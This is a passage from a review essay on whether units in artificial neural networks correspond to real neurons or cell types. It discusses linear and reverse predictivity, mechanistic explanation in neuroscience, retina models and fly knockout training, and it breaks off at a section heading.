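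Rotating the units can't change a ridge regression score, so the autoencoder must have done more than rotate them. It learned its features without any brain data, and the gain in voxel prediction may mean that they are closer to what the brain represents. But a longer list of nonlinear features could also predict voxels better for reasons unrelated to superposition, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be constructing new representations rather than recovering existing ones. They also say it's uncertain whether brains use superposition. Because regression combines many features for each voxel, the gain doesn't show that any single feature matches a single voxel, let alone a neuron.

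Liu and colleagues found a similar effect between two pretrained vision networks, DINO and CLIP. For most of the layers they compared, one network's sparse features predicted the other's activity better than its raw activity did. However, they trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct each network's activity from the other's features, which favours that outcome.

### Predicting the units from the neurons

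Regression can also hide a mismatch by giving a weight near zero to any unit that doesn't help. A network could therefore predict neurons well while many of its units have no counterpart in the brain. This is a reason to predict in both directions, as Thobani and colleagues recommend. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used the responses of macaque IT neurons to predict each unit of a network, and called the score reverse predictivity.

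Networks that explained about 50 per cent of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT neurons could not predict. Predictions from one monkey to another worked equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry comes from a real difference between networks and brains, not from the method. They call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the ones it predicts badly "unique". How well IT predicts a network's units overall depends on the number of dimensions in the network's activity, its training objective, and whether training made it resistant to tiny image changes designed to mislead it.

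A related conference abstract by the same researchers, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques that saw 1,320 images and had to tell pairs of objects apart. The asymmetry appeared in AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The 10% of units that the neurons predicted best were also better than the worst-predicted 10% at predicting which images people and monkeys would find hard. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the published version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, reports that the images showed ten objects, including a bear, a face and a chair. The researchers also used 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

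A few hundred sites are a tiny sample of IT, so some "unique" units might have counterparts that the electrodes missed. Comparing two monkeys doesn't fully rule this out, because both brains are sparsely sampled, whereas the experimenter can read every unit of a network. The behavioural result is better evidence that the distinction is real. If units counted as unique only because of where the electrodes happened to land, they should predict behaviour as well as the rest.

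But a common unit need not match any single neuron, since it is predicted from a weighted sum of many neurons. Which units count as common or unique also depends on the axes. Suppose the recorded neurons carry the cat signal from the earlier example and nothing about cars. They predict the cat unit perfectly and the car unit not at all, so the cat unit is common and the car unit is unique. After the rotation, each mixed unit is half cat, and the neurons explain 50 per cent of each. The average is the same as before, but neither unit is clearly common or unique. A small number of unique units could therefore mean that the network resembles the brain, or that features the brain lacks are spread evenly over the network's units.

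### Training a network that neurons predict better

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reduced the asymmetry by changing how a network was trained. They used neural data only for evaluation. They started with a ResNet-50 that learns without labels, by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of the same photograph. In the ordinary version of this network, activity at 168 IT sites explained only 12 per cent of the variance in the average unit of the chosen layer.

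They then added a penalty that controls how the layer's activity is spread over its principal components. If component *i* has a share of the variance proportional to *i*^(−*α*), the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first when *α* = 1 and about a thirtieth when *α* = 1.5. A larger *α* therefore concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. The penalty grows with the difference between the layer's *α* and a chosen target.

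With the largest values of *α*, reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 per cent. Forward predictivity, the usual score for predicting neurons from units, went down. Kostousov and colleagues combined the two in a score that Muzellec and Kar had introduced, which is high only if both are high:

$$\text{two-way score}=\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

*F* is forward and *R* reverse predictivity. The two-way score rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. The figures suggest a larger loss in forward predictivity than the modest one Kostousov and colleagues describe. With *R* at 12 per cent and a two-way score of 20, the formula gives an *F* of about 60 per cent. With *R* at 29 and a score of 31, it gives about 33. Rounding makes the first estimate uncertain by ten points or more, but the drop is still large.

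Reverse predictivity may have risen more because the network's activity became simpler than because it became more like the brain's. Activity that varies along fewer dimensions is easier to predict from neurons, and the number of effective dimensions did fall as *α* rose. Among the fifth of units that IT predicted best, reverse predictivity reached 45 per cent with the largest *α*, while forward predictivity fell to 37 per cent. At intermediate values of *α*, the two were nearly equal. The two scores can therefore move closer together partly because the network predicts the brain less well, so similar scores mean little unless both are high.

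### Features that many networks share

Network features that are foreign to the brain might also be rare among networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared the second-to-last layers of 162 vision networks, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They didn't compare single units, which they thought had no standard counterparts in other networks.

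For each network, the researchers computed how similar its activity was for every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects. They then looked for 50 dimensions that together reproduced these similarities. Each photograph has a value of zero or more on every dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. For every two networks, the researchers paired the dimensions one to one and measured how closely the partners agreed across the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance.

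The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with about 0.84 between separate runs of the method on the same network. Most networks had both widely shared dimensions and dimensions specific to them. Raters judged whether the 64 photographs with the highest values on a dimension shared an object, a concept or a visual appearance. They found nothing in common for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions corresponded to kinds of object, such as animals or food.

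Mahner and colleagues found that networks with more universal dimensions predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the networks. Architecture, training objective, training data, size and accuracy each did not explain which networks had more of these dimensions. They think the dimensions may reflect the visual world that networks and animals share. Muzellec and Kar had earlier found a similar division within single networks. Some units were well predicted by IT and helped to predict behaviour, while others were poorly predicted by IT and did little to predict behaviour.

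The peculiar dimensions contributed as much to a network's similarity structure as the universal ones did, so they can't be dismissed as noise. A good part of what a network represents is therefore both hard to describe and specific to that network.

The study doesn't show whether networks share units. Rotating a layer leaves the similarity between any two photographs unchanged, so two networks could share all 50 dimensions without sharing a single unit. The evidence that units recur comes from Khosla and Williams's tests, which show only that units recur more often than random mixtures would.

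## What is lost when a unit stands for no known cell?

Some units recur in separately trained networks, but few neurons closely match any single unit, so researchers still predict most neurons' responses from weighted sums of many units. Even when these predictions are accurate for new photographs, they may not help with the many physiological experiments that change the circuit instead of the image.

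### Silencing a type of cell

Suppose a weighted sum of 500 units predicts a V4 neuron well, and you want to know how the neuron would respond if one type of nearby inhibitory cell stopped firing. Experimenters can silence cells with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons genetically modified to have light-sensitive channels. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists this technique alongside drugs that target particular receptors and the removal of genes. Experimenters use all of these to alter one part of a mechanism at a time and learn what it contributes.

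To predict the effect of silencing inhibitory cells, you would have to change the part of the model that corresponds to them, and none of the 500 units does. Units with negative weights lower the predicted response, but those weights come from the fitting procedure and need not reflect any inhibition. Suppose the neuron gets only excitatory input, of strength *a*, and the layer has one unit with the value *a* + *b* and another with the value *b*. The best weights are 1 and −1, because (*a* + *b*) − *b* = *a*. If an image gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the model correctly predicts 5 − 2 = 3. Without the second unit it predicts 5, although silencing inhibitory cells would do nothing to this neuron. Rotating the layer would also change which weights are negative, without changing any of the model's predictions.

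More recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because different circuits can produce the same responses. Here are three that respond identically to three images:

| Circuit | Excitation | Inhibition | Response | Response without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation only | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Inhibition subtracts | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 |
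| Inhibition divides | 2, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 6, 12 |

In the last circuit, the response is the excitation divided by one plus the inhibition, a simple form of divisive normalisation. A weighted sum fitted to the responses is the same for all three circuits, so you can't use it to predict which result you will get when you silence the inhibitory cells.

Cutting a connection is similarly hard to reproduce in the network. If an experiment blocks the input from one group of V2 cells to the V4 neuron, none of the network's weights corresponds to the blocked connection. You could find the mixture of units in an earlier layer that best predicts those V2 cells and remove it, but that would remove the signal from every unit in the next layer, whereas the experiment removed it from only one neuron.

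A feedforward network has no feedback connections, so it makes the same prediction whether or not you block the feedback from IT to V4. That prediction would be right only if the feedback made no difference, which is what the experiment tests.

The model does predict what happens when you change the image, which can give an experimenter some control over the brain. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari discuss a 2019 experiment in which Bashivan and colleagues used a network and a linear mapping to design images for particular sites in macaque V4. Some images drove a site beyond its usual maximum, and others were meant to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. Grujičić and Illari accept that this goes further than predicting responses to photographs, but point out that it connects V4 only to the image and doesn't trace how the neurons'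 activity affects later areas or behaviour. Driving neurons beyond their normal range may also reveal little about how they normally work.

### Constraints from wiring

A model whose units stand for known cells has to agree with what anatomists know about those cells. Suppose a circuit has ten cell types. There are 100 possible connections among them, counting each direction separately and including connections within a type. If anatomists find only 30 of these, the modeller can set the other 70 weights to zero before looking at any responses.

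Knowing the type of the sending cell also fixes the sign of each remaining weight, because a cortical neuron generally either excites all the cells it contacts or inhibits all of them. A unit in an ordinary convolutional network can have a positive weight to one unit and a negative weight to another. The cortex would need an extra inhibitory cell on the negative path to do the same.

Without such constraints, the choice among the many sets of weights that fit the data has to depend on something else. Cadena and colleagues, for example, relied on penalties that kept most of their model's weights near zero. Such penalties improve predictions, but they favour small weights whether or not the cells are connected. In the simulated zebrafish, good test scores weren't enough to recover the mechanism, but information about the circuit's structure made recovery possible.

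### Timing

A feedforward network gives one number per unit for each image, and researchers compare it with a neuron's average spike count over a window of time. Suppose one neuron fires five spikes in the first half of the window and one in the second half, while another fires three in each half. Both fire six spikes, so the model can't distinguish them. The first pattern might arise because inhibition arrives soon after excitation and cuts the response short. A model with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells could predict when that happens.

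The layers of a convolutional network have an order, but nothing in the network determines how many milliseconds each layer should take. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers, while the ventral stream has four main areas, each of which starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before. Feedback makes it even harder to match layers to times, because a neuron's late spikes may reflect signals from higher areas that its early spikes do not.

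### Testing the same component in another laboratory

Physiologists can identify a retinal cell as a midget or a parasol cell, two types that differ in size and connections, and find the same type in another animal. Different laboratories can then measure the type's responses, trace its connections and silence it, and a model of the type has to agree with all their results.

The 500 weights for the V4 neuron are specific to one neuron in one monkey and to one trained network. A second laboratory will record other neurons, and if it trains its own network, it will have different units. The two can compare prediction scores, but they can't check whether they have tested the same component, so a result about the synapses of one laboratory's neuron can't correct the other's model. Evidence that units partly recur across networks doesn't help much, because a recurring unit may still match no particular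 neuron.

### Kaplan and Craver's requirement

These complaints rest on a philosophical view about what makes a model explanatory. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to identifiable components of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, their activities or the way they are organised. The mathematical relations between the variables must also correspond to causal relations between the components.

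One case they discuss is the difference-of-Gaussians model, which describes a round receptive field as a narrow bump minus a wider one. If you only fit the formula to a cell's responses, it summarises how light affects the cell. The model would satisfy the requirement if, for example, the narrow bump stood for input from one set of cells and the wide bump for input from another. An experimenter could check this by silencing the second set, which should remove the wide bump.

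A Gabor function fits the map of a simple cell's receptive field very well, and one of its parameters is the length of the field's stripes, but the formula doesn't explain what sets that length. In Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme, a row of LGN cells excites the simple cell, so silencing the cells at one end of the row should shorten the receptive field. The scheme may be wrong, but it predicts the effect of an intervention because its parts stand for cells.

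The weighted sum of 500 units is more like the Gabor function because no term in it corresponds to an identifiable cell, although the sum has far more parameters and predicts responses to photographs much better.

### Cao and Yamins's reply

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) agree that explanations should describe mechanisms, but argue that this doesn't require a unit for every neuron. Yamins also led the 2014 study that predicted IT responses from networks optimised to recognise objects. He and Cao point out that every description of a mechanism leaves out details. An experimenter who averages spikes over a tenth of a second has decided that their exact timing doesn't matter for the question at hand, and so has a modeller whose network outputs a single rate.

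They add two conditions to Kaplan and Craver's requirement to decide which details a model may leave out. One is that the model must run on new images and perform the task you want to explain. A diagram with one box for each cortical area fails because it can't recognise anything in a photograph, so the model needs many units within each area.

The other condition concerns the mapping. No two monkeys have the same V4 neurons, so comparing their brains already requires a transformation, such as predicting each neuron in one animal from a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Cao and Yamins propose using the same kind of transformation between a model and an animal. They call the weighted sum of units a synthetic neuron, and they think this mapping is as mechanistic as one between a model and a single animal can be. Layers then correspond to brain areas, and neurons to mixtures of units within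 a layer.

These conditions exclude some accurate models. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron from its input, and it did so very well. Cao and Yamins don't count it as a mechanistic model of the neuron, because its layers correspond to no part of the cell. They also reject a huge network with a single hidden layer, even if it recognises objects perfectly, because nothing in it corresponds to the sequence of visual areas.

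They compare the choice of level to describing a computer chip. The chip's voltages vary continuously, but at normal speeds you can describe it accurately in terms of logic gates that are either on or off. If you run the chip too fast, that description is no longer accurate and you have to describe the voltages.

The comparison also shows a limit of Cao and Yamins's reply. They want to explain rapid responses to images under normal conditions, and silencing a cell type is not a normal condition. They say that nobody expects the same drugs to work on a network as on a brain. By their own standard, a model detailed enough to explain recognition may be too coarse for a narrower question, so their reply makes losing predictions about drugs or silenced cells acceptable for some purposes but doesn't recover them. You could still simulate damage to a whole area by removing the corresponding layer,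 but in a strictly serial network this would block every signal to the output, which might not happen in the cortex.

Their reply recovers some of the constraints from wiring, since the layers have to follow the order of the visual areas and each has to cover the visual field. It doesn't recover the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory synapses, which they acknowledge ordinary networks ignore, or the timing within a response. They think a complete match will probably require feedback and recurrent connections.

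Matching layers to whole brain areas helps most with testing the same component across laboratories, because any laboratory can find V4 in any macaque. But researchers disagree about which network layer corresponds to V4. Grujičić and Illari note that Bashivan and colleagues followed the usual hierarchy, with V4 in the middle of the network, while Sexton and Love found that every area matched a late layer best. Both groups used linear mappings with some kind of intervention. If the assignment of layers to areas depends on the test, even the model's large-scale parts aren't yet settled.

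In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) makes a related objection to representational similarity analysis, another common method. It measures how differently a system responds to the two images in each pair, then compares these differences between two systems. Grujičić argues that different ways of measuring them pick out different mechanisms, and that nobody has established which of those mechanisms matter for recognition. Grujičić and Illari suggest that building networks on an explicit hypothesis about which layer corresponds to which brain area would reduce the problem.

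### Does the cortex have functional cell types?

Requiring each unit to stand for a cell type assumes that the cortex has distinct cell types, as the retina clearly does. Cao and Yamins think that almost every retinal neuron might have a close counterpart in another animal of the same species, and they consider linear mappings too loose even for V1 and IT. A set of weighted mixtures of Gabor filters need not include any unit that is itself a Gabor filter, yet simple cells appear in every animal's V1. But cells that share a recurring kind of response can form a continuous range rather than a separate type.

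Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, looked for functional types with networks trained directly on neural recordings. In such a network, all neurons share the same layers, and each has its own list of weights on the last one. Neurons with similar lists respond to images in similar ways, so distinct types should appear as separate clusters of lists. Previous studies had found no clear clusters in mouse V1, perhaps because training did not encourage them. Nellen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls each neuron's list towards one of a chosen number of cluster centres.

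They trained each model three times from different random starting points and scored how well the groupings of neurons agreed. The score is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. If neurons come in ten types and you ask for ten clusters, every run should find the same ones. If you ask for 15, the runs will split some types in different ways, and agreement will fall. If neurons vary along a continuum, the boundaries are largely arbitrary for any number of clusters, so no number should stand out.

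In one retina from a marmoset, a small monkey, the method's clusters closely matched the known cell labels, with an agreement score of 0.96. The retina had 145 labeled cells of four types, the rarest with only five cells.

For V1, Nellen and colleagues used recordings from seven mice and tried between 5 and 60 clusters. Agreement between runs was about twice as high as when they clustered the weights of an ordinary network, but it didn't peak at any number of clusters. When they strengthened the pull towards the cluster centres, the clusters looked more separate in plots, but the networks predicted the neurons' responses less well and agreement between runs didn't improve. The extra separation apparently came from erasing real differences between neurons. They conclude that mouse V1 probably has no discrete functional types, and that its excitatory neurons form a continuum.

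This is good evidence because the same method found the types where they exist. But it is limited to responses to grey images in mice, and the researchers recommend combining function with anatomy and genes, which distinguishes more types in the retina than function alone. They also applied the method to 1,000 neurons from macaque V4. Agreement doubled there too, but that doesn't settle whether V4 has types.

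If the excitatory neurons of the cortex form a continuum, there are no excitatory functional types for a unit to stand for. A modeller could still give each unit a place on the continuum, or let a group of units stand for a group of neurons. A continuum would therefore make Cao and Yamins's mapping between whole populations look more reasonable. But the problem with the silenced cells would remain, because experimenters can select inhibitory cells by the genes they express, whether or not their responses form separate clusters. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons would also still be different kinds of cell, even if each kind varies continuously.

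### From a mechanism in the model to a hypothesis about the brain

Even a full account of how a network computes its answer would not by itself explain the cortex. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the domain the model describes. A network can predict data with computations different from those that produced them. Researchers then have to test the hypothesis with behavioural experiments, new measurements or interventions on the real system, preferably without relying on the model.

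In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) studied the occipital place area, a region outside the ventral stream that responds strongly to scenes, while people looked at 50 pictures of rooms. Part of its activity reflects where in a room one could walk. A network trained to name types of scene accounted for more than half of that part, though it was never trained to find paths. They then experimented on the network and found that its information about paths depended heavily on fine detail, horizontal and vertical edges, and the lower part of the image.

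Earlier studies had found similar preferences in this region or in scene-selective cortex generally, and they independently support these results. Pictures of what the network's units prefer also suggested that the region encodes large, extended surfaces and the junctions between surfaces, a hypothesis that new experiments could test. None of this required matching units to cells, because the hypotheses concern which parts of an image matter to a region.

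In testing hypotheses about circuits, Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect on singing doesn't show what the region itself does. A model with a unit for each cell type would therefore also need to reproduce how the rest of the circuit reacts to the silencing.

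Some experiments can reveal a mechanism without identifying cell types. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Neurons on both sides of a motor area stayed active during the delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover by the end of the delay. So each side can apparently hold the plan and restore the other. The experimenters only had to distinguish the two sides to reach that conclusion, which supports Cao and Yamins's view that the right level of detail depends on the question.

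Neuroscientists disagree about how much mechanisms matter if predictions are good enough. *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022) treats predictive models as tools for making decisions and holds that people should judge them by whether they suit their purpose. On this view, a network that helps to design a visual prosthesis doesn't need units that stand for cells. In contrast, *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, argues that prediction can't replace explanation. Its example is L-DOPA, a drug that eases Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. A program might predict a patient's improvement from the headaches, but treating the headaches wouldn't undo the improvement. To find the relations that survive an intervention, you have to measure and manipulate the parts of the system. Another Transmitter essay, *Can AI do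 neuroscience without understanding*, warns that models trained on huge recordings may provide answers without insight, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes.

*Trading places* also doubts that silencing experiments will be enough to explain circuits. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because you may have to silence every combination of them. Twenty neurons have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. If they belonged to four types and you could treat the neurons of each type as interchangeable, there would be only 2⁴, or 16. Known cell types would therefore make experiments on a circuit far more manageable, provided that the neurons within a type really do the same job.

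## What can be learned when units are tied to known cells?

Anatomists can sort the neurons of the retina and of the fruit fly's visual system into types that recur in every individual of a species. For both systems, researchers have built networks whose hidden units correspond to particular cell types. One group trained a network on the output of the retina, then looked for recorded cells that matched its hidden units. Another silenced the same cell types in flies and in a model, and a third copied the fly's wiring into its network.

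### A network trained on the retina's output

In the retina, photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres lead to the brain. Amacrine cells make mostly inhibitory connections with both bipolar and ganglion cells. Bipolar and amacrine cells are called interneurons because their connections stay inside the retina.

McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, trained small convolutional networks to predict the firing of ganglion cells in the retinas of tiger salamanders. The stimuli were white noise (a checkerboard whose squares flicker at random) and photographs jittered to mimic eye movements. Networks with three layers predicted the responses to both almost as well as the cells' own variability allowed, and adding more layers didn't help. Linear-nonlinear models did much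 worse. The network did better with 25 minutes of recording than these models did with 60, even though it had about 150,000 parameters to their 4,000 or so.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, give an anatomical reason for using three layers. Signals in the retina are strongly rectified at three stages, when bipolar cells release transmitter, when amacrine cells do, and when ganglion cells fire. They gave each of the two hidden layers eight channels, the smallest number that came close to the best accuracy. Each channel repeats one filter at every position, much as cells of one type tile the retina. They trained models on 26 ganglion cells from three retinas.

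They then compared the hidden units with voltage recordings from 43 interneurons in other retinas, which had not been used in training. Seven were bipolar cells, 26 were amacrine cells and 10 could have been either. The retinas and the model received the same white noise. For each interneuron, the researchers searched all 16 channels at every position for the hidden unit with the most similar signal. They used each unit's signal before its rectifier, because the voltage in a cell's body also precedes the rectification at its terminals.

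This test is much stricter than linear predictivity, because each interneuron had to match a single unit rather than a weighted sum of many. Searching over positions adds little freedom, since distant squares of white noise flicker independently and only a unit whose receptive field is in the right place can match. The choice was effectively among 16 channels, far fewer than the AlexNet units that Pospisil and colleagues had searched for matches to V4 neurons.

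The best-matching unit correlated with an interneuron about as well as the most similar other interneuron in the set did. Maheswaranathan and colleagues treat this similarity between real cells as the most one could expect from a model. That limit may be too low, because the set had only 43 interneurons, mostly of kinds that respond to dimming light, and some probably had no partner of their own type.

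Networks trained from different starting weights ended up with nearly the same hidden units. The units that matched interneurons best also tended to recur in models of other retinas. The match is inexact because the model's units had stronger surrounds than the real cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't claim that the first layer corresponds to bipolar cells and the second to amacrine cells, and some amacrine cells matched first-layer units.

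### Reducing the network to a few pathways

Physiologists had discovered many of the retina's more surprising responses with flashes and moving bars. Networks trained only on jittered photographs reproduced most of these responses, although the photographs contained no moving objects. The exception was the response to an object moving differently from its background, which appeared only after training on films of swimming fish, which contain such motion.

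Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, used an earlier version of the model to ask how it produces four of these responses. They wanted to find the few hidden units responsible for each one. To do so, they split the model ganglion cell's response *r* to a stimulus *s* into contributions from the first-layer units:

$$r=\sum_{c,x,y}A_{cxy},\qquad A_{cxy}=z_{cxy}\int_0^1\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_{cxy}}\Big|_{\alpha s}\,d\alpha$$

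Here *z* is the weighted sum computed by the unit in channel *c* at position (*x*, *y*). The integral averages the unit's influence on the output as the stimulus goes from a grey screen (*α* = 0) to full contrast (*α* = 1).

Suppose a ganglion cell's response is *z*₁ − *z*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, and a stimulus gives *z*₁ = 4 and *z*₂ = 1. The response is 2. As the contrast rises from zero to its full value, the cell stays silent for the first third of the range, so each input affects the response over only the remaining two thirds. The contributions are 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 and −1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.67, which add up to exactly 2.

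The first layer has 8 channels at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units. When the whole screen flashes, all the units in a channel respond identically, so their contributions can be added to give eight sums, one per channel. A moving bar varies in only one direction, so it gives 8 × 36 = 288 sums. Tanaka and colleagues then kept only the channels with large contributions and used them to build a network with one hidden layer. In the table, an ON channel makes the ganglion cell fire when the light gets brighter, and an OFF channel makes it fire when the light gets dimmer.

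| Phenomenon | What the ganglion cells do | Reduced network |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted stimulus response | Fire a burst when a flash is missing from a regular series | One OFF and two ON channels |
| Latency coding | Fire sooner when the contrast changes more | A fast OFF channel excites, and a slow ON channel cuts the response short |
| Motion reversal | Fire a burst at a fixed delay after a bar turns back | One channel drives the burst, and another cuts off its late part |
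| Motion anticipation | Respond ahead of a moving bar's lagging image | One channel excites, and another inhibits behind the bar |

The reduced network gave a new explanation of the omitted stimulus response, the burst of firing that follows when a regular series of flashes stops. The burst comes later when the flashes are further apart, as if the retina stored the interval between them. One earlier theory required bipolar cells to oscillate in time with the flashes, which recordings did not confirm. Another explained why the burst starts later but not why it peaks later. In the reduced network, one ON channel peaks early and sums over several flashes, so it contributes most when they follow each other quickly. The other peaks late and depends only on the last flash. As the flashes slow down, the early channel's contribution fades and the burst peaks later.

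When Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis for the 2023 paper, some of the mechanisms differed. The omitted stimulus response now involved two OFF channels and one ON channel, with an OFF channel helping to drive the burst. For latency coding, they found delayed inhibition within both the ON and the OFF pathways. This fits better with older drug experiments, in which the OFF pathway still showed latency coding when the ON pathway was blocked.

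Two networks can reproduce the same response with different channels, so the reduced networks are best treated as hypotheses, though they are specific enough to test. Silencing OFF bipolar cells should leave the burst largely intact if the 2019 account is right, but weaken it if the later one is. Blocking ON cells would not distinguish the two accounts, because ON cells contribute to the burst in both.

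The model also simplifies the retina's anatomy. A single unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, which real interneurons rarely do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect correcting this would require more than eight types per layer. All the model's signals pass through its second layer, although bipolar cells in the retina also contact ganglion cells directly. Because the model's filters cover only 400 milliseconds, it can't reproduce adaptation that takes seconds.

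In mammals, researchers have so far linked the outputs of such models to cell types more than they have linked the hidden units. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes using a network to search for the coloured, moving stimuli that mouse ganglion cells respond to most strongly. The cells were sorted into types, so other laboratories can look for a given type and study its circuit.

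### Silencing the same cell type in a fly and in a model

Training produced the match between hidden units and interneurons in the retina, but nothing in the procedure ensured it. In the fruit fly, researchers can build such a match into the training because they can switch off one type of cell at a time.

Signals leave the fly's optic lobes through a narrow set of neurons. Many of these are lobula columnar (LC) neurons, named after the part of the optic lobe where they start. Each LC type covers most or all of the visual field and usually sends its fibres to its own small target in the central brain. In *Visual projection neurons in the Drosophila lobula*, Wu, Nern and colleagues (2016) described 22 LC types and bred flies with a genetic switch that needs two parts to work, chosen so that both occur together almost only in one type. Activating single types with light made some flies jump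 into the air and others walk backwards.

In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) used such lines to study courtship, in which a male chases a female and sings by vibrating a wing. In each of 23 groups of males, they blocked the synapses of one LC type. They filmed and recorded 459 pairs of flies, including controls. From the films they reconstructed what each male had seen as a sequence of grey images, with a fly drawn at the right place, size and angle.

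Their model has a convolutional part that represents the optic lobe, a layer of 23 units, and a final part that turns the activity of those units into behaviour. It uses the last ten frames, about 300 milliseconds, to predict the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds and the probability of each of three kinds of song. Before training, the researchers arbitrarily assigned each of the 23 units to one silenced LC type. They then trained the model on all the flies together, using a method they call knockout training. When an example came from a male with LC6 silenced, they set the LC6 unit to zero and adjusted the weights to predict what that male did, but when it came from a control male, they left all the units on.

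A simplified case shows why this ties units to cells. Suppose a male's speed is the sum of two signals, one from cell type A about the female's size, with a value of 3, and one from cell type B about her position, with a value of 1. Model 1 has one unit for each signal. Model 2 has one unit for each of two mixtures, (size + position)/√2 and (size − position)/√2, and computes the same speed by multiplying the first mixture by √2.

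| | Nothing silenced | A silenced | B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fly | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 1, one signal per unit | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2, mixed signals | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The two models predict normal flies equally well, just as a layer and its rotated copy get the same linear predictivity. They can be told apart only by how well they predict flies with silenced cells, and knockout training penalises the mixed model for its errors on those flies.

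Cowley and colleagues say that if silencing a cell type doesn't change behaviour, the model can't infer what that type responds to. Only the 23 units in the middle of the model are meant to match neurons. The other parts, which the researchers made flexible to get accurate predictions, have no counterparts among real cells.

### How well the units matched the neurons

Cowley and colleagues tested how well the units matched the neurons by measuring calcium signals, which rise with a neuron's activity, in five LC types while males watched moving spots and a simulated female. They had trained the network without neural recordings, and they compared each type's recording only with the unit assigned to it in advance. For the sequences with the simulated female, the units explained about 35 per cent of the repeatable variance on average. Networks of the same design did worse when they were trained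 with a random unit set to zero for each example, or with no units set to zero.

When the researchers fitted a weighted sum of all 23 units to each LC type, the figure rose to about 65 per cent. The extra 30 points measure how much of a neuron's response the model represents outside the unit assigned to that neuron. Some of this gap may come from the recordings, because the males walked on a ball with their heads fixed and were not courting. Even so, the model only partly achieves the one-to-one match it was designed to have.

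### Courtship takes several cell types

The silencing results only partly fit earlier work suggesting that each LC type detects one thing and drives one behaviour. Silencing LC10a, which earlier studies had linked to following the female, kept males from starting to chase. But silencing six other types, or groups of types, raised the share of one kind of song, and silencing LC6 or LC26 made males chase more persistently. Silencing a single type never made a male behave as if he were blind.

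There are far too many combinations of cell types to silence in real flies, so Cowley and colleagues silenced combinations in the model. They switched off one unit after another, each time choosing the one whose loss harmed the predictions least, until the predictions collapsed. Switching off any one unit alone made little or no difference, so removing single units, as studies of image-recognition networks have done, can miss what they contribute. Removing units in combination showed that most contributed to several kinds of behaviour and that every behaviour depended on several units. In one test, only the simulated female's size changed. Switching off ten of the units did not alter the male's predicted forward speed, but switching off all the others instead changed it a lot. Types known for triggering escape, such as LPLC2, also contributed.

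The model predicts that LC types share inputs and targets. Cowley and colleagues checked this in FlyWire, a complete wiring diagram of a female fly's brain. About 60 per cent of the cell types that feed the silenced LC types contact at least two of them, and about 56 per cent of the types they feed receive input from at least two. The wiring therefore allows the LC types to work together, but it doesn't show that they do so in courtship. The diagram is also of a female, while the model is of males, though researchers have since published a male diagram. Silencing a predicted combination in real males would be the decisive test.

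Ten networks trained from different starting weights differed in some details, but in all of them courtship needed several cell types. The account of what each type does is less reliable, because it comes only from the network that best predicted behaviour and neural responses.

### A network with the fly's own wiring

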